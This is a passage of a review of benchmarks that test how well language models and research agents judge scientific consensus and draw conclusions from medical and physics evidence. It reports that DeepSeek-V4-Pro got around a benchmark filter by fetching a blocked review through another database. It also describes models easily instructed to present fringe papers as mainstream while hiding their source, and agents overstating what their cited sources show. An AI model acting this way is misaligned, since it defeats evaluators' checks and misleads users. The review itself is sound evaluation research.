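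The scale also has no score for opposition. A paper arguing that crystal vibrations can't explain copper-based superconductors would get a 0 for that mechanism, the same as a paper that never mentions it. So the scores can show which ideas attract support, but not which ones most physicists have rejected.

### What selecting by citations does to dissent

Choosing the most cited papers keeps the task manageable and leaves out much work that nobody used, but it can also remove dissent. If 20% of the papers on a question dissent from the majority, and a dissenting paper is only a third as likely as the others to reach the top 10%, dissent would make up about 8% of the selected papers. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in superconductivity, where several rival camps publish highly cited work. For a claim that looks settled, like the one Greenberg studied, it could remove nearly all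 the contrary evidence.

In part of their analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each paper's scores by its citation count, so a paper with 1,000 citations counted 100 times as much as one with 10. They acknowledge that the system doesn't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones. If hundreds of physicists cited a paper to dispute it, their citations would therefore increase its weight in the analysis.

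The weighting also favoured newer experimental and computational techniques. With both adjustments, support in papers on superconducting elements such as lead shifted away from crystal vibrations, the standard explanation for their superconductivity. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reveal "emerging reinterpretations". The shift seems more likely to be an effect of the weights, and reading the few papers that gained the most weight would help settle the question.

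The paper mentions that complete consensus is hard to reach even among its authors. Their disagreement could have been useful data. Surveying superconductivity researchers on the same nine mechanisms, with an option to reject each one, would show whether the model's map resembles what physicists believe.

### Separating support from contradiction

*Quantifying Scientific Consensus in Biomedical Hypotheses via LLM-Assisted Literature Screening* (2026) describes a system that avoids two of these problems. Someone supplies a hypothesis and a set of papers, and the model reads each paper separately to decide whether it supports or contradicts the hypothesis. Papers that contradict the hypothesis therefore get their own label, and papers with few citations still count.

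The preprint also tests the labels against known answers in BioNLI, a set of biomedical statements, and reports high accuracy. Combining several models gave more stable and slightly more precise results than using one. This is better evidence of accuracy than the superconductivity study offers, but it covers only individual judgements. The system also performed well on several well-established hypotheses, though the models may have learned the expected conclusions in training. A harder test would use hypotheses on which experts are divided or have recently changed their minds.

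To measure consensus, a model would have to work out how many independent groups wrote the papers, even if its labels were perfect.

### The Consensus Meter

Consensus, one of the search tools in the earlier tests on retracted papers, gives the public a simple count of papers for and against a claim. For some questions, it shows a coloured bar called the Consensus Meter, with the share of papers that answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, reports September 2025 tests of the tool.

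According to the company, Consensus searches the literature before using a language model, so every paper it cites is real and the model can only go wrong by misreading one. The free Quick mode summarises up to ten abstracts. The paid modes cover up to 20 or 50 papers and read the full text where they have access. McGill OSS found no invented references, which supports the company's main claim. But this design doesn't ensure that the ten papers represent the field, and McGill OSS couldn't tell how the tool chose them.

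When asked whether ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, can treat cancer, the tool wrote that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but the meter beside this answer showed mostly support. McGill OSS saw similarly misleading meters for several other questions, including whether skin quickly absorbs fentanyl.

The meter works by *vote counting*, in which each study gets one vote whatever its size or quality. Eight promising experiments in mice would outvote two large trials in which the drug failed to help patients. Vote counting can also hide a real effect. If a treatment works but each of ten small studies has only a 30% chance of detecting it, a majority will report a benefit just 5% of the time. Systematic reviewers therefore normally weigh studies instead of counting them.

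The wording of a question also affected the answer. When McGill OSS asked about the "benefits" of cupping, an alternative therapy that applies suction to the skin, the tool gave a favourable answer. When asked for the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it stressed the lack of high-quality evidence. The tool used different papers for the two answers, and a search for benefits probably favours papers that report benefits. Much of the criticism of such therapies also appears in blogs and magazines, which the tool doesn't search.

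This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the wording, because the answers also varied when the question stayed the same. McGill OSS asked three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is during pregnancy, and only one answer explained that the illness a woman takes the drug for might account for the apparent risks to the child. The tests are also more than a year old. Still, asking explicitly for the scientific consensus takes no extra effort, and a reader who asks both ways can see whether the answer depends on the question.

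### Knowing what not to read

Experts disregard some papers when they judge the consensus in their field. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing which papers to ignore is an important skill, which scientists learn by spending years talking to others in their field. Much of this knowledge never appears in print. For example, physicists rarely publish rebuttals of fringe papers, so a model that searches for written objections may find none.

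On this view, models usually give mainstream answers because mainstream science dominates the text they learn from, not because they can judge whom to trust. Collins and colleagues tried questions that the usual text doesn't cover. They asked several models to write up the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO's supposed detection of a neutron star of 10 solar masses orbiting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. But the request presented the discovery as fact, so some models might have flagged the problems if asked to check it.

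For the main experiment, the researchers built two custom versions of ChatGPT 5.1 in November 2025. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative theories, on either gravitational waves or the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They told the models to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to provide references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists on the team then gave the answers to 11 questions marks out of ten.

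| | Marks out of ten |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 | 6 to 10 |
| Versions with viXra papers | 0 to 2 |

The altered model's answers included, for example, the claim that one can derive the fine-structure constant from the best way to pack spheres. The ordinary version's answer was that there was no theoretical basis for this. The non-physicists on the team could not have told which answers were wrong.

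The experiment shows that anyone can easily make a model present fringe claims as accepted science, and that a user might not notice. It doesn't show that models can't recognise fringe work, because the instructions forbade the comparison that would have exposed it. The ordinary version's marks suggest that a model can report a well-established consensus without having taken part in the conversations that produced it. To test the argument about expert judgement, researchers could mix viXra papers with mainstream ones, remove the website names, and ask a model which papers specialists would take seriously.

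## Do models reach the conclusions that experts draw from the evidence?

Researchers can compare a model's conclusion with that of a systematic review instead of asking what experts believe. In a systematic review, a team of experts assesses all the studies on a question and draws an overall conclusion. Most tests use reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose volunteer authors assess medical treatments. Cochrane reviews follow a standard format, list the studies behind each conclusion and often state how certain the evidence is, so they are fairly easy to turn into an answer key.

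A review's conclusion is one team's judgement of the evidence, not a measure of scientific consensus. If only three small trials have tested a treatment, a careful review team might call its effect uncertain even though nearly all doctors believe it works. Reviews also contain published criticism, such as when a team reports that a trial's methods were weak.

### Drawing a conclusion from supplied studies

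In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave models the studies behind a review and asked for the review's conclusion. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. A typical question is whether survival with one treatment is higher than, lower than or the same as with another. The model can also answer "uncertain effect", if the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, or "insufficient data". The models read the full text of 114 of the 329 studies and the abstracts of the rest.

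DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of the 25 models, at 62.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%, but with 284 questions that difference is too small to show which model is better. The best clinician beat every model but scored below 75%. The clinicians had limited time, whereas a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average. Their errors suggest that even experts find it hard to reproduce a review's conclusions quickly.

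Accuracy rose with model size up to about 70 billion parameters, but little beyond that. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1, but a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's outputs was more accurate than the ordinary version. Extra medical training usually lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the supplied text got longer, though this may be because questions with more text involve more studies and are therefore harder.

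Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scepticism toward weak studies. One question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients with a fungal infection. One study found a significantly higher risk and another found no significant difference. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases and the estimates were imprecise. The diagnosis is also subjective, and the people making it knew which treatment each patient had received. The model answered that the risk was higher.

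This was typical. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Telling them to describe each study's design and grade its evidence didn't solve the problem. Here the model has to notice weaknesses in the evidence itself, whereas tools that include retracted papers in topic overviews miss an explicit warning.

The models' apparent lack of scepticism may be partly due to missing information. The annotators checked that the supplied texts contained the necessary numbers, but not that they revealed each study's flaws. An abstract may not mention, for example, that the people diagnosing patients knew which treatment each patient had received. But abstracts are more likely to show small numbers of cases and imprecise estimates, so missing details probably explain only part of the result.

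Models can also be too cautious. In three trials, untrained bystanders gave CPR either with continuous chest compressions or with pauses for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so the model answered "no difference". But the review combined the trials and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%).

For example, suppose the three trials were equally large and each found the same 21% benefit. Each trial's interval would run from about 12% lower survival to 66% higher, so no single trial could rule out that the methods were equally good. Combining the trials narrows the interval by a factor of √3 (on a logarithmic scale), which is just enough to exclude "no difference". The model had counted three inconclusive trials as three votes against an effect. The Consensus Meter's vote counting can lead to the same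 mistake.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study on its own supported the review's answer, but only 41.2% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also decided which answer each study supported. If it misread the studies one at a time, it would probably misread them together too.

### Finding the studies as well

MedEvidence supplies the right studies, but a research agent normally has to find them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a question and asked for a one-paragraph conclusion based on the open web. Its benchmark, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026, each from a different Cochrane review. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended.

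An agent could find the review and copy its conclusion, so Jung and colleagues built a filter that removes Cochrane pages, pages with the review's title, and search results newer than the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past an early version by using a review's memorized identifier to request the article from another database. The researchers then blocked this method.

To score an answer, a program splits both the answer and the review's conclusion into single facts. GPT-5.4 mini then labels each fact in the answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Precision is the share of supported facts multiplied by one minus the share of contradicted facts. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the answer covers.

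Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports ten and contradicts two. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the answer covers four of the ten facts in the review's conclusion, recall is 0.40. The F1 is then 0.42. These are the average F1 scores of some of the systems tested:

| System | No search | Search, review available | Search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
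| o4-mini Deep Research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

With the review blocked, searching barely helped Claude and lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini. When it could search, GPT-5.1 wrote longer answers that covered slightly more of the review's facts but added more claims that the review didn't support.

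Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 with the review blocked, although no model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. The dashboard on the SciConBench website tests the latest model from each of seven leading labs every month, so the record may soon be broken.

A true fact lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, so a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that most of an answer is false. With the review blocked, o3 Deep Research's answers contained about 30 facts on average, while the reviews' conclusions contained about ten. The judge compared each answer with summaries of the review, so a correct detail from a single trial would often lower the agent's precision. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as answers. The score of a second expert team that had not seen the review would be a more useful comparison, but no such team took the test.

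Depending on the system, 44.8% to 84.0% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. This measure penalizes long answers. If each of the 30 facts in an answer had a 2% chance of contradicting the review, 45% of such answers would contain a contradiction. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement between two doctors who labelled the same facts had a kappa of only 0.52.

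Even so, some of the errors were serious. Agents reported the effects of treatments backwards, presented "very uncertain" evidence as firm and gave effect sizes that none of their sources contained. Of the 20 agent logs that Jung and colleagues examined, 18 contained mistakes in combining the evidence, but only six contained mistakes in finding or choosing sources.

Jung and colleagues also tested consumer services without blocking the review, as people would normally use them. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contained a fact that contradicted the review. Someone with a medical question may therefore do better to ask a tool for the relevant Cochrane review and read the review's conclusion themselves.

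A newer benchmark, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), uses only conclusions from Cochrane reviews published from July 2026 onward, which current models are less likely to have learned in training. Its author drafted the scoring guides from those reviews, and physicians are still checking the guides.

### When the studies disagree

Someone who asks about a disputed paper needs a model that can recognise a real dispute. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested this in November 2026 with 3,602 questions, each accompanied by two to four abstracts. They sorted the questions into four categories and asked eight models to identify the category:

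| Category | What the abstracts show | Questions | Average share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The findings agree or complement each other | 1,440 | 80.5% |
| Apparent conflict | The findings seem opposed, but different study conditions explain why | 901 | 47.8% |
| Substantive conflict | The findings are opposed, and the abstracts don't explain why | 780 | 50.6% |
| Insufficient evidence | The abstracts don't answer the question | 481 | 76.7% |

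The models tended to underestimate disagreement. On average, they labelled 34.9% of substantive conflicts as merely apparent and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible. A model that made these mistakes when describing a paper's reception would make the literature look more settled than it is.

The models also had to answer each question. For a substantive conflict, they were supposed to choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. For example, a model should normally give more weight to a randomised trial than to a preliminary study. Even when the prompt named the category and explained this rule, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched the reference conclusion only 33.85% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra matched it 19.1% of the time, and the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, 4.1%. In the other three categories, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Terra both scored above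 90%.

Naming the category and giving the rule raised agreement on substantive conflicts by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. The category shows that the studies disagree and the rule requires a choice, but neither identifies the stronger study. The models committed to one conclusion about twice as often (20.4%, up from 10.0%), but they also gave more unsupported reasons and contradicted themselves more. They didn't choose a conclusion in 69% of the remaining failures, while misreading the abstracts explained only 1.5%.

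A model that declines to choose isn't always wrong, though. One question is about how the hormone ANP affects renin, which helps regulate blood pressure. ANP stimulated renin in some rat studies and inhibited it in others, and the reference answer is inhibition. If a reader wants to know what researchers have found, "the studies disagree" may be the better answer. The reviewers also judged answers that an automated method had proposed instead of choosing their own, and other experts might have preferred different conclusions. In 42% of Gemini's failures, at least one of the supplied studies supported its conclusion.

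MedEvidence seems to show the opposite problem, since the models it tested gave definite answers when they should have expressed uncertainty. The answer keys explain part of the difference. Cochrane reviewers can call an effect uncertain, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept only conflicts in which they considered one side clearly better supported. MedEvidence also requires models to choose a label, while the newer benchmark lets them write a noncommittal answer. In both tests, the models had trouble judging how much weight to give each study.

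The scores may understate what current models can do, because GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning turned off and Gemini 3.6 Flash ran with as little as possible. But MiniMax-M3.1-Flash kept its normal reasoning and still matched only 13.5% of the reference conclusions, so reasoning alone may not solve the problem. The scores also depend on the judge. In a sample of 144 answers about substantive conflicts, the main judge accepted 14.6% and a second judge accepted 23.6%.

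The order of the documents can also affect an answer. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect document. GPT-4o answered 94.5% correctly when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second. Polzak and colleagues found no significant effect when they shuffled the studies in MedEvidence, so the effect of order may depend on the model or the task.

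### Do answers acknowledge opposing documents?

A standard fact-checking program may approve a claim if any source supports it, even if three others contradict it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each claim in an answer against every document separately. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first measure is the share of claims in conflict, and the second is the average share of opposing documents. A claim with three documents for it and one against counts as 0.25 in the second measure.

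In one study, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports on 100 topics, using web pages that disagreed with one another. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to be balanced hardly helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of conflicting claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4% with a brief instruction and to 50.2% with detailed rules. The detailed rules made Qwen3 slightly worse.

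These figures may overstate how much of each report was one-sided. If a report says "one study found a benefit, but another found none", the program may split this fair description of the disagreement into two claims and mark both as in conflict. The method also treats every source as equally reliable, so a report that stated a well-established fact without qualification would get a worse score if a document from a conspiracy website contradicted it.

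Telling a model about the conflicts in its sources can improve its answers. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% after it received this feedback and answered again. An instruction to consider the evidence carefully raised it only to 86.8%. But the feedback can do harm if the model responds by siding with the majority. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing was illegal too.

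### Conclusions stronger than their sources

A research agent can cite a relevant source for every conclusion and still overstate what the sources show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing" and measured it in October 2026. Their scoring method works as follows:

1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
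2. For each conclusion, one agent searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and a second, sceptical agent searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. The program groups the evidence by topic, so that findings about speed, for example, aren't weighed against findings about accuracy.
4. A judge model rates the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion materially overstates the evidence.

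One conclusion that scored 5 was that a way of training models across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" differences between the institutions' data while strictly preserving privacy. The cited documents showed that the method reduces both the problem of data differences and the risk to privacy, but eliminates neither.

Singha Roy and colleagues scored seven systems on questions from four datasets. Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, two OpenAI models with web search, overstated the least. Sol's average ranged from 1.82 to 1.93 across the datasets and Luna's from 1.66 to 1.95. Gemini Deep Research overstated the most, with averages from 3.05 to 3.27. These are the results on the largest dataset, ResearcherBench:

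| System | Average score | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

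The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. When the judge gave a conclusion a score of 3 or more, a human annotator did the same only 62% of the time. The annotators gave the same score as each other on only 58% of conclusions, though they were within one point on 96%.

One likely cause of overstatement is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of 65 reports it opened none. It relied mostly on excerpts from search results, typically about 585 characters long, which often leave out a study's limitations. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its cited pages, although the researchers had to identify opened pages differently for the two models.

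To test this explanation, they had both models write their reports again. They gave the models the full text of the documents the original report had cited, instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, or both.

| What the model received | Luna 5.6, conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5, conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
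| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving models both the documents and the instructions removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. In one original report, a model wrote that a system learning new tasks should protect old knowledge flexibly and never freeze it permanently. Given both, it listed freezing as one of several workable methods.

The method checks a report only against the documents it cites. An agent that never found a paper's critics could get a good score for a one-sided account, because the sceptical agent would have no critical documents to search. Someone checking a paper's reception would therefore also need to count how many of the known critics the report includes.

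### Why one study found that models matched experts

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study covers 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. Four models assessed each paper using a detailed questionnaire about its methods, reliability and strength of evidence, and three experts answered most of the same questions.

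GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano matched the experts overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more lenient. For instance, one paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates. One Gemini model judged that it met eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other judged that it met all ten.

The task was easier than those in the other studies in two ways. Models assessed one paper at a time, so they never had to combine conflicting results. The questionnaire also included direct questions about sample size, statistical errors and limitations, whereas a model answering an ordinary question has to address these without being prompted.

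The cancer study's scoring was also more lenient. MedEvidence has one correct answer per question, and even the best clinician got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The cancer study measured whether adding a model to the three experts lowered the group's average pairwise agreement. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so half of the new average still comes from agreement among the experts. If the experts agreed 80% of the time and the model agreed with them only 60% of the time, the average would fall only to 70%. With 24 papers, a small drop could also go undetected.

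The models did much worse at finding contradictions within a paper. A human evaluator had found 13, such as inconsistent descriptions of the mice used. When the models read the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of these, and the other two models found none. When they read only the relevant sections, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano nine. These three models could therefore recognise most of the contradictions but rarely noticed them in a full paper. GPT-5 also found five contradictions in the full papers that the evaluator had missed.

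The researchers want to build a system that combines such assessments into an overall judgement about whether a microbe causes a cancer. They have not yet tested that step, where most of the agents that Jung and colleagues examined went wrong. They could start by asking the models and the experts to judge, from all 24 papers, whether the virus causes the cancer.
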